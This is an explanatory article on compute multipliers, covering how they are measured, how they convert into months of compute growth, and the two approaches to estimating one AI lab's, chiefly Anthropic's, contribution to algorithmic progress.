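# Measuring One AI Lab's Innovations as Compute Multipliers

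## What a compute multiplier is and how it becomes months

A compute multiplier measures how much a better way of training AI models reduces the computation needed. If a new method reaches the same result as an older one with half the computation, its compute multiplier is 2. Developers have increased the computation behind their largest models at a fairly steady pace, so a multiplier can be converted into the number of months of ordinary growth that would have brought the same gain. Researchers use multipliers to compare innovations and to track the field as a whole. Using them to estimate how far a single company has moved AI forward is harder and more disputed.

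Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a natural choice for this measurement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase "compute multiplier" several times in interviews in 2023, according to the blog post *Compute Multipliers* (2023), and the company's safety policy includes a version of the measure.

### Why more compute gives more capability

A language model is a network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network predicts the next small piece of a text (a token), and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The model's loss is its average error on new text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where the training compute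 C is about six operations for each of N parameters on each of D training tokens.

More compute therefore means a larger network, more text, or both. A larger network can represent patterns that a smaller one can't, and more text supplies more patterns to learn. Increasing only one helps little, because a small network can absorb only so much text and a large one needs enough text to train its parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains this balance in detail.

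When developers strike that balance, loss falls along a regular curve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) established this for language models: loss follows a power law in compute. In the form Lu uses,

L(C) ≈ E + K × C^(−κ)

where E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and K and κ are constants fitted to data. The exponent κ is small. With κ = 0.063, the value Lu uses for illustration, doubling the compute removes only about 4% of the loss above the floor, and multiplying it by ten removes about 13.5%. Progress along the curve is predictable and expensive.

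The curve is an empirical regularity, and its slope differs between experimental settings. Loss is also not the same as usefulness, so any measure built on the curve can miss what people want from a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

### The multiplier and its baseline

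Anson Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026, explains compute multipliers with a graph of capability against training compute, where each step along the compute axis is a tenfold increase. An older method appears as a rising line. A better method appears as another line to its left, because it reaches each level of capability with less compute. The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute multiplier, and the vertical distance is the capability a developer gains by switching to the new method with the same compute. Ho adds that this assumes the lines are parallel, which they may not be.

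Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the picture into a procedure, under the name "compute-equivalent gain":

1. Train a model in the old way with compute C, as efficiently as that method allows, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the new method, and record its higher performance.
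3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide. The multiplier is C′/C.

If the old method would need five times the compute to catch up, the multiplier is 5. Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because nobody wants to pay for the larger run with the old method. Researchers usually read C′ off a fitted curve instead. For example, *LeRoPE* (2026) tests a change to how a model tracks word positions. It builds a loss curve for the standard technique from models of several sizes, joins the points with straight segments, and finds where that curve reaches the new method's loss. The sizes are a factor of ten or more apart in compute, and the paper acknowledges that joining them with straight lines overestimates the multiplier.

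Because the scaling curve is flat, small errors in the measured loss or the assumed floor become large errors in the multiplier. With Lu's exponent, a method that cuts the loss above the floor by 4% has a multiplier of about 2, and one that cuts it by 10% has a multiplier of about 5.3.

A multiplier also depends on its baseline, which includes at least the older method and the measure of performance. The choice of measure can change the result enormously. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned on human examples and preferences. They found a multiplier above 3,900 for following instructions, but no gain on many standard language benchmarks. A poorly tuned older method also makes the comparison unfair, because it inflates the multiplier.

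A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the compute multiplier of the methods used to train it, relative to a stated baseline. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods with a multiplier of 4 over those of 2023. The model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 FLOP by 2023 standards, meaning that a developer restricted to 2023 methods would need that much compute to match it. The figure would be larger relative to 2020 methods, and 10^25 FLOP relative to this year's methods.

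Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), since replaced, used the concept to decide when a model needed safety testing. It defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. A fourfold increase over the last fully tested model required a new full assessment. Anthropic described the metric as fairly new and left open the option of replacing it.

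Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger model (the teacher), is hard to measure as a compute multiplier. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a multiplier of more than 30 if the teacher's training compute is left out. But someone had to train the teacher first, and distillation does not let a developer whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP exceed what that run achieved.

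### Where the measure came from

The phrase "compute multiplier" is recent, but the measurement goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), written at OpenAI. Its fixed target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images in the ImageNet test. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs, mostly from public code, until each one matched that accuracy, and counted the operations it took.

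The compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which the paper reports as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Over the same period, the original Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient. The most efficient design measured, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the images than AlexNet and half as much computation per pass.

These numbers describe image classifiers from before the current generation of language models, and they were uncertain even then. Hernandez and Brown noted that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and that stopping it there would have reduced the 44-fold gain to 30-fold. Epoch AI later showed that choosing an easy or a hard target can change this kind of estimate by about a factor of ten. Its own estimate for image classification was a doubling every nine months, with a 95% interval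 from 4 to 25 months.

The idea of effective compute has lasted better. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They defined the baseline as the compute needed to scale up 2012 models, with more parameters, more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". They called this part of the paper speculative.

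A compute multiplier excludes gains from faster chips and better use of those chips, because they lower the cost of each operation without reducing the number of operations. Cost can therefore fall much faster than the number of operations. For a harder ImageNet target, Hernandez and Brown measured a 10-fold fall in operations over about four years, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost 184-fold in less than a year. If a lab's main strength is running its chips well, a compute multiplier would reflect little of that strength, however much it helps the lab in practice.

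Two of Hernandez and Brown's comparisons each concern a single research group. OpenAI retrained its system for the video game Dota two months later with a fifth of the compute, and AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at the board game Go a year later with an eighth of the compute. They kept these rates separate from the trend for images because each came from one group over a short time. Anyone measuring a lab today should probably be similarly careful not to treat a burst of progress as a yearly rate.

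### From a multiplier to months

Suppose training compute ordinarily grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has grown by g^t. A method with multiplier M is worth as much as the growth over the time t at which g^t = M. Solving for t and counting in months gives

months = 12 × ln(M) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For g, take 4.1, the yearly growth in the compute budgets of notable models that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, adopt from earlier work (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the current figure for frontier language models, the most capable of their day, at 5). A 2× multiplier is then worth 12 × 0.693 / 1.411, or about 5.9 months. A 4× multiplier is worth about 11.8.

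The second answer is twice the first because 4 is 2 × 2, and multiplying two multipliers adds their months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to define a doubled rate of progress. If an ordinary year brings 3× more compute and 3× better algorithms, effective compute grows 9×, and two years of such progress in one year would bring 81×. Doubling 9× to 18× would represent only about 16 months of progress.

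Converting M to months requires the logarithms. Dividing M by g happens to give nearly the right answer for multipliers of 2 and 4 when g is 4.1, which makes the mistake hard to notice. But for a method that improves nothing, with M = 1, division gives almost three months instead of zero.

The months-equivalent is how long a developer who keeps the old method would have to wait for compute growth to provide the same gain. It does not by itself measure a lab's lead over its rivals, who may already have the same method or find it next month. The conversion also relies on compute growing at the expected rate, although a developer has to pay for that growth.

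### Two ways to find one lab's multiplier

The formula requires a value of M for the whole lab, and there are two common ways to get one. The more direct way is to list the lab's innovations, measure a multiplier for each, and multiply the results together. For example, three innovations with hypothetical multipliers of 1.2×, 1.3× and 1.5× would give an M of about 2.3×, or seven months at g = 4.1.

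This assumes that each method helps as much in combination as it does alone. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption on a set of published improvements to language models, starting from an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a gain of 21.7×, but a model trained with all the changes together gained only 7.9×. At g = 4.1, the predicted gain converts to 26 months of progress and the measured gain to under 18. Their models were very small, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a modern lab. Still, such overlap seems likely wherever several methods address the same weakness, and it inflates the estimate.

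The other way starts from the whole field. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, then over T years the field's combined multiplier is r^T. Assign the lab a share s of that progress and its own multiplier is

M = r^(s × T)

If r = 3, T = 3 years and s = 15%, the field's multiplier is 3^3 = 27 and the lab's is 3^(0.15 × 3), or about 1.6×. At g = 4.1, that comes to about 4 months. The 15% share is made up for illustration and isn't an estimate for Anthropic or any other lab.

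The share is used as an exponent because progress compounds. With 15% for the lab and 85% for everyone else, the two multipliers are about 1.64 and 16.5, which multiply to the full 27. Taking 15% and 85% of 27 directly would give about 4 and 23, which multiply to 93, more than three times the actual progress. It would also put the lab's contribution at nearly 12 months instead of 4.

Outsiders can easily take this route because it doesn't require a list of the lab's secrets. Its weakness is that s has to account for everything particular to the lab, and someone has to justify that number by deciding who deserves credit for what. The months are proportional to s, so a critic who thinks the fair share is 30% will get twice as many. The value of r is also uncertain. Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and Ho's best guess is around 10. With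 Ho's value, the same invented share would give almost nine months.

### Three views of what the number means

Researchers disagree about whether either calculation measures a real property of a lab. One view is that experiments like those of Davidson and colleagues or *LeRoPE* can measure each innovation separately, and that combining the results, after correcting for overlap, gives the lab's multiplier. Another is that a lab's efficiency can be measured from the models it releases, regardless of the methods used to build them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) takes the second approach. It uses the scores of 793 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the contributions of scale, progress shared across the field, and the company behind each model.

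Gundlach and colleagues give grounds for a third view, that no innovation has one fixed multiplier. They treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), and a single multiplier as the value of that function at one scale. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as training runs got larger. On that view, anyone who reports a lab's 2× multiplier also has to report the size of the training run used to measure it.

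## The view that a lab's innovations can be priced one by one

Amodei states this view most clearly in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones at lower cost. He describes a curve that relates spending on training to performance, and innovations that shift it. With a 2× compute multiplier, a developer who needed $10 million to train a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks now needs $5 million. He writes that every leading company regularly finds many multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally very large ones of about 10×.

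In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that algorithmic progress shifted the curve by about 1.68× a year, and in 2025 he guessed the rate was about 4×. Eight small finds or two medium ones would be enough to produce a 4× shift in a year. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as in the earlier examples, a small find is worth about a month and a half of compute growth, a medium one about six months, and a very large one about 20 months.

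His multipliers are broader than the definition used here. He thinks in terms of training cost, so he includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the same chips. He notes that the 2020 estimate left these out, so some of the increase from 1.68× to 4× may come from counting more kinds of savings.

The case for measuring each innovation separately starts with how labs decide which changes to include in an expensive training run. The obvious way is to test them on smaller models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes leading labs running experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is small only compared with a full training run. A lab that works this way ends up with a list of changes and their measured gains. Each comparison can hold everything else fixed, which nobody can do with finished models from rival companies. The lab also has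 a strong reason to measure carefully, because a gain that isn't real wastes part of the next big run.

### How researchers measure one innovation

Researchers usually measure an innovation's compute multiplier with a ladder, a series of models of increasing size. They train the series from scratch twice, once with the old method and once with the new, and fit a curve of loss against compute to each set of results. The horizontal gap between the curves gives the multiplier.

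*Puro-2B* (2026), a project to train a small language model on consumer graphics cards for no more than $5,090, tests, for example, MuonH, a variant of the optimizer Muon. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text. The test uses a ladder of five model sizes, from 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The fitted curves give MuonH a multiplier of 1.19× over Muon, almost exactly what Amodei calls a small one. The paper acknowledges that applying this number to a much larger run assumes the gain persists beyond the top of the ladder.

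*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) compares two optimizers with AdamW, the long-standing default. At a fixed loss, Muon has a multiplier of 1.55× and a modified version, MuonMD, has 2.01×. The confidence intervals are narrow, at 1.49–1.63 and 1.94–2.11, but they reflect only the scatter of the results around the fitted curves. The fit assumes that enough compute could bring the loss to zero. That may be harmless over the range tested, but the intervals don't account for any error it introduces.

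According to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), two training runs with identical settings can differ by chance by about 0.1% in final loss. With Lu's exponent from the previous section, that is an error of roughly 2% in the multiplier, or 5% if two-thirds of the loss is irreducible. An error of that size would not hide a 1.2× gain, but it could hide a 1.02× gain, which is a problem if a lab's progress includes dozens of gains that small.

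Poor tuning of the old method causes far larger errors. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers after tuning each one fairly, and most of the advantage over AdamW that earlier papers had reported disappears. Even the best alternatives reach only 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) finds that most of the gain from a change to Muon's weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, came from a badly tuned baseline, although a small real advantage remained. A lab could therefore list a better optimizer at anything from 1.1× to 2×, or from less than one month to about six months, depending on who did the tuning.

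### Pricing several published techniques

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, measured the compute multipliers of a handful of well-known techniques in one set of experiments. They used nanoGPT, a compact open-source program for training models like OpenAI's early GPT-2, to train models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every model trained for 50,000 steps on the same collection of web text. For each technique, they counted how many steps a model using it took to match the plain model's final loss. Steps take about the same compute within each size, so a model that matched that loss in half the steps had a multiplier of 2. If the modified model never matched it, they counted how many steps the plain model had needed to reach the modified model's best loss.

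Most of the techniques concern attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. RoPE encodes token positions as rotations, and FlashAttention rearranges the calculation so the chip moves less data. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the stored values, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. Layer normalization, the exception, rescales the signals inside the network to keep training stable.

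| Technique | Multiplier, 50M parameters | Multiplier, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| RoPE | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization, RoPE and FlashAttention together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The paper's headline figure of 3.5× comes from the smaller model. At 4.1-fold yearly growth, a 3.5× gain takes between 10 and 11 months, while the larger model's 1.8× takes five. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers used only one compute budget per size and fitted no curves. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps a full-size nanoGPT model needs to finish learning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* found that optimizers often change rank during training, so gains measured this early may not last.

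Sanderson and colleagues took numbers from other papers for techniques that were too big to test, and these estimates are much less precise. They put mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, at 7× to 11×. The 11× figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 (2.8 million) with those used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (30.8 million), two models that differ in many other ways, including the chips. The 7× figure is more reliable, as the researchers note, because it comes from models matched on compute. Gundlach and colleagues use 2× for the same design, so estimates for this one technique range from 6 to 20 months of progress.

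### Gains made after pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Techniques that developers apply afterwards can add a lot of capability with little extra training, so they tend to get the largest multipliers. Davidson and colleagues reviewed such techniques in 2023 and put the typical gain at 5× to 30× on relevant tests. The extra training usually used less than 1% as much compute as the original training.

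They searched published results for cases where a small model that used a technique beat a larger model that didn't, and ran no experiments of their own. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the technique's multiplier. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though its tools included a translation system.

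Davidson and colleagues extrapolated when they had no convenient pair of models to compare. For example, training a grading model on human judgments of each step in a mathematical solution raised scores by 8 percentage points. In the same tests, about 200 times more compute raised scores by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the technique's multiplier is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

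The same kind of calculation can give badly wrong results. For Minerva, a Google model trained further on scientific text, it gave a multiplier of 1.2 million on a mathematics test when combined with majority voting among the model's answers, equivalent to about ten years of compute growth. The researchers considered some of these estimates implausibly high and warned that a huge multiplier may only mean that extra compute barely helps on the test.

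These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Asking a model to reason step by step, or training it on human feedback, has long been routine, so a lab can't count either as an innovation over current practice.

Reasoning training is a more recent innovation, in which developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for correct results, to teach it to work through a problem at length before answering. Amodei treats this as a change of paradigm and discusses it separately from ordinary compute multipliers, but Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated a multiplier for it in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart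 o1. The estimate was about nine times as much on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on the order of 10× on the mathematics tests MATH and Mock AIME.

Small errors in a benchmark score lead to large errors in the compute multiplier. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* shows GPQA Diamond scores rising by around 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, once models are large enough to do better than guessing. At that rate, an error of three points in a model's score changes its multiplier by a factor of almost 1.8. The multiplier also depends on which benchmark is used. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked.

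A deeper objection is that reasoning models do better partly because they write much longer answers, so customers pay for some of the gain each time they use the model. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* makes this argument, treating reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make more computation useful when a model answers. A compute multiplier excludes that recurring cost. The 10× figure fairly measures what a developer saves in training, but it probably overstates the efficiency gain of the whole system.

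### From separate gains to a total

Multiplying the multipliers of individual innovations gives the right total only if each innovation saves the same proportion of compute with or without the others. Suppose 40% of the compute in a training run goes to duplicate text. A filter that removes the duplicates cuts the compute needed to 60%, for a multiplier of 1.67×. A second filter that finds the same duplicates also scores 1.67× when tested alone. The product is 2.8×, but using both filters still gives only 1.67×. Multiplying can also underestimate the total. If the second filter removed a different 40% of the run, the two filters together would give 5×.

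In practice, the product seems to be too high more often than too low. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, multiplying the three separate gains predicts 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger, against measured totals of 3.48× and 1.80×. Each prediction is too high by about half a month of progress. The gap was much larger for Gundlach and colleagues' longer list, where overlap removed about a third of the predicted months. A lab's real list would be longer still. Twenty innovations of 1.2× each multiply to 38×, or 31 months, but if overlap removed a third of the months, the total would be about 12×, or 21 months.

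A lab can avoid the problem by training one ladder of models with all of its innovations and another with none. The gap between them is the correct total, however much the innovations overlap. But it doesn't show how much each innovation contributed, and that contribution can depend on the order in which they are added. Davidson and colleagues list six changes that Google DeepMind made, one after another, to its programming model AlphaCode. Together they raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. When the developers added tags and ratings to the training examples, the share fell from 7.7% to 6.8%, and the next change raised it to 10.6%. This sequence doesn't show what the tags and ratings would have contributed on their own, or whether the later change depended on them.

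Known innovations also add up to far less than the progress measured for the whole field. An earlier estimate put the field's gain since 2012 at 22,000×. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for about 76×, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested. They attribute most of the gap to a few innovations whose gains grow with compute. Epoch AI's Anson Ho suspects that better data also explains a large part of the gap, because the algorithms behind GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough to account for the roughly million-fold gain that his preferred rate implies.

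The gains from data are particularly hard to itemise. The online comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives the example of Gopher, a model family that DeepMind trained in 2021. Gopher matched the scores of two 2023 families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a test of common-sense reasoning with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter could find no algorithm in the Gopher paper that explained this, and one reply pointed out that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Even with the published paper, outsiders could not tell which innovation gave DeepMind its 10× advantage.

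### The dispute over system-level savings

The same comment also disputes an estimate that better engineering, such as splitting the work more cleverly across chips, had made training up to 20 times more efficient. The commenter, who acknowledges that Claude 4.6 drafted most of the text, puts the gain at about 2×.

The evidence is utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. Nvidia's Megatron-LM reached 30% on a single chip in 2019, and Google's PaLM reached 46% on about 6,000 chips in 2022. In 2024, MegaScale reached 55% on 12,000 chips, and Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on 16,000. Llama 4 reached 39% on 32,000 chips in 2025. The highest of these figures is less than twice the lowest. The writer who had proposed the 20× estimate welcomed the data but kept the estimate in a reframed form, saying that a gain of that size is still possible on fixed hardware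 if the starting point is an early, slapdash program.

The two estimates therefore measure different things. Utilisation has changed by less than 2×, but that doesn't show what would have happened without the engineering, because larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips. Suppose a team moves to a cluster 16 times larger, where its old software would fall from 40% utilisation to 10%, and rewrites the software to stay at 40%. Measured utilisation is unchanged, but the run costs a quarter of what it would have with the old software.

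The commenter also argues that such savings don't multiply. FlashAttention can make attention three times faster, but if attention takes up a fifth of the run, the whole run becomes only about 1.15 times faster. A run at 39% utilisation can also gain at most another factor of 2.6 from higher utilisation.

None of this shows up in a count of operations. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, FlashAttention's multiplier was exactly 1, but training time fell from 484 minutes to 320. Amodei's broader definition includes system savings, and choosing between 2× and 20× changes a lab's total by about 20 months.

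### Anthropic's list

Anthropic has published several innovations that could be assigned a compute multiplier. In 2022 it described training assistants on human feedback, and then constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. In 2024 it released computer use, which lets Claude operate a desktop, and the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. In 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "extended thinking", its name for reasoning at length before answering.

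| Anthropic's work | Known multiplier | Closest measured equivalent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | None | InstructGPT: above 3,900× for following instructions, no gain on many benchmarks |
| Constitutional AI | None | None |
| Computer use and the Model Context Protocol | None | Toolformer: above 20× on some tests, no gain on translation |
| Reasoning training and extended thinking | About 10×, range 1× to 100× | o1: about 9× on GPQA Diamond |
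| Pretraining design, optimizer and data | Unpublished | Not applicable |

The only estimate for Anthropic comes from Ho and Berg, who compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had to assume that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. They considered this plausible because Anthropic called it an upgraded version. Their estimate ranges from 1× to 100×, or zero to 39 months. They attribute the gain about equally to the training and the longer thinking, so on the central estimate the training alone would be worth about 3.2×, or ten months. OpenAI had released o1 first, which raises the separate question of how much credit Anthropic should get.

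Constitutional AI's multiplier depends heavily on what is measured. Gundlach and colleagues class it among methods that make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient, so its multiplier for pretraining efficiency is 1. It might score very highly on a test of how well a model follows its instructions, as InstructGPT did, but no one seems to have tested this.

The last row of the table is probably the most important, and it is blank. Amodei's regular finds are mostly changes of this kind, and Anthropic keeps them secret. He did disclose that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that no larger or more expensive model played a part in its training. The second fact rules out distillation from a bigger model, but neither fact gives a multiplier for any innovation. Three years of progress at 4× a year come to 64×, or about 23 small finds. If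 Anthropic kept up with that rate, by its own discoveries or by adopting other people's, almost none of the work is on the public list.

No one appears to have published an itemised total for Anthropic or any other leading lab. The closest thing is a single figure from Meta, given without a breakdown. Fortune (2026) reported that when Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it said it could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, after nine months of work on model design, optimization and data.

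Meta's 10× figure can be compared with the trend, as Amodei did with DeepSeek-V3's training cost. He argued that a year of ordinary progress would make training about 4× cheaper, and that DeepSeek-V3 was weaker than the leading American models by a further factor of about 2. A cost 8× lower than theirs would therefore have been on trend and not a sign of unusual innovation. Amodei runs a competitor, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. Muse Spark came out about a year after Maverick, so the same correction would reduce Meta's 10× to about 2.5×, or eight months of ordinary progress. Some of that would still be catching up if Maverick was behind the field to begin with.

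## The view that a lab's efficiency can be read from its released models

A finished model reflects everything its developer did to train it, including methods the developer keeps secret. An outsider can therefore estimate a lab's efficiency from a model's training compute and performance, without knowing which innovations the lab used. If one lab's models consistently score higher than other models with the same compute and release date, the gap measures that lab's efficiency.

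*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* applies this reasoning to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its authors, Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT, took most of their scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran the same tests on more than 4,000 downloadable models. They added scores for closed models, including Claude and GPT-4.5, from other collections, and gathered training token counts by hand from developers' pages and release papers.

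### Separating a lab from its compute

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, the broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with a correction for lucky guesses. No score can exceed 100%, so a tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points to a high score than to a middling one. Mertens and colleagues deal with this by using log-odds. For a score y, the log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper limit. Their equation is

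ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here C is training compute, calculated as C = 6ND, and the slope β is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. The models are grouped into three release windows of nine to 12 months, and the period effect is the same for every model in a window, so it represents progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect is a constant for each of ten major developers, measured against a group of small ones, and the model effect is what the other terms don't explain.

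Across all 809 models, the slope is 0.789. With ten times the compute, a model that scored 50% would score about 69%, and one that scored 15% would score about 28%.

An effect becomes a compute multiplier when it is matched with the extra compute that would raise the log-odds by the same amount. Multiplying compute by M adds β × log₁₀(M). If the effect is e, then

β × log₁₀(M) = e, so M = 10^(e/β)

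An effect e equal to the slope β therefore matches the gain from ten times the compute. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth used so far, compute takes 19.6 months to grow tenfold, so an effect of e is equivalent to 19.6 × e/β months of compute growth.

Each effect is divided by the slope, so a flatter slope makes every effect look larger. With a slope of 0.789, an effect of 0.7 corresponds to a compute multiplier of 7.7×, or 17 months. With a slope of 0.467, which the researchers found for the larger half of the major developers' models, the same effect corresponds to about 32×, or 29 months.

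### How far apart the labs are

Shared progress between the first window and the last is 7.5×, equivalent to 17 months of compute growth. The midpoints of the two windows are about 20 months apart, which implies roughly 3.5× a year, not far from Amodei's guess of 4×. But the middle window's effect is 0.702 and the last window's is 0.692, so the estimate places the whole gain before mid-2024. Progress is unlikely to have stopped then, so the changing mix of models on the leaderboard probably affects the estimate as much as better methods do.

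All ten major developers get more from their compute than the small ones. The factors range from 2.3× for DeepSeek to 60.5× for Microsoft and marginally more for Nvidia. Expressed in months, the range is 7 to 35. Mertens and colleagues regard this as clear evidence that some developers have a "secret sauce", meaning anything that makes one company's training consistently more efficient, such as better data, fine-tuning, engineering or teacher models.

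Models from the same lab also differ widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile is 41 times more compute-efficient than one at the 10th. That is a gap of 32 months, nearly as wide as the gap between Microsoft and the small developers. Some of it must be error in the compute figures, because the model effect includes any such error. But if even half of those months are real, a lab's average efficiency is a poor guide to the efficiency of its next model.

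When the researchers repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress rose to 11× and the spread within labs rose to 186×. The researchers suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. This points to a limit of the approach, because tuning a model for a particular test raises its developer effect just as a better training method would.

### Dividing the credit among overlapping causes

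The researchers also calculate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. Their regression on all 809 models has an R² of 0.526, meaning that it explains 52.6% of the variation. Dividing this share among compute, period and developer is difficult because the factors overlap. Companies with good methods also tend to train big models, so some of the variation could be attributed to either developer or compute.

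Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developer alone explains 25%, and both together explain 50%. If compute enters the regression first, it gets 40% and the developer gets the remaining 10%. If the developer enters first, it gets 25% and compute gets the remaining 25%. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages the two orders, giving compute 32.5% and the developer 17.5%.

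For any number of factors, the credit for factor j is

φ(j) = average over all orders of [R² with j and the factors before it − R² with only the factors before it]

The three factors, compute, shared progress and the developer, can enter the analysis in six orders. In the full sample, compute accounts for 32%, shared progress for about 7% and the developer for 14%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. The developer's share ranges from 14% to 34%, depending on which models the researchers include.

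This 14% should not be used in the formula M = r^(s × T) as a lab's share of the field's progress. It covers the differences among all developers, and a lab that lags behind adds to it as much as a lab that leads. It is also a share of the variation among models, most of them far from the frontier, rather than of progress over time. A method that one lab invented and everyone else adopted counts as shared progress, so the inventor's developer effect includes none of it.

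### What moved the frontier

The most important result for judging a single lab comes from comparing the best models. Mertens and colleagues compare the top scorer in their first window, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top scorer in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. To measure efficiency, they also compare the first model to pass 15% on MMLU-Pro with the smallest later model from a major developer to do so.

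| Change in log-odds from | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. The growth in compute alone accounts for more than the entire gain. The change of developer from Meta to OpenAI corresponds to a compute multiplier of only about 2.2×. GPT-4.5 was also inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, and this outweighed the gains from shared progress.

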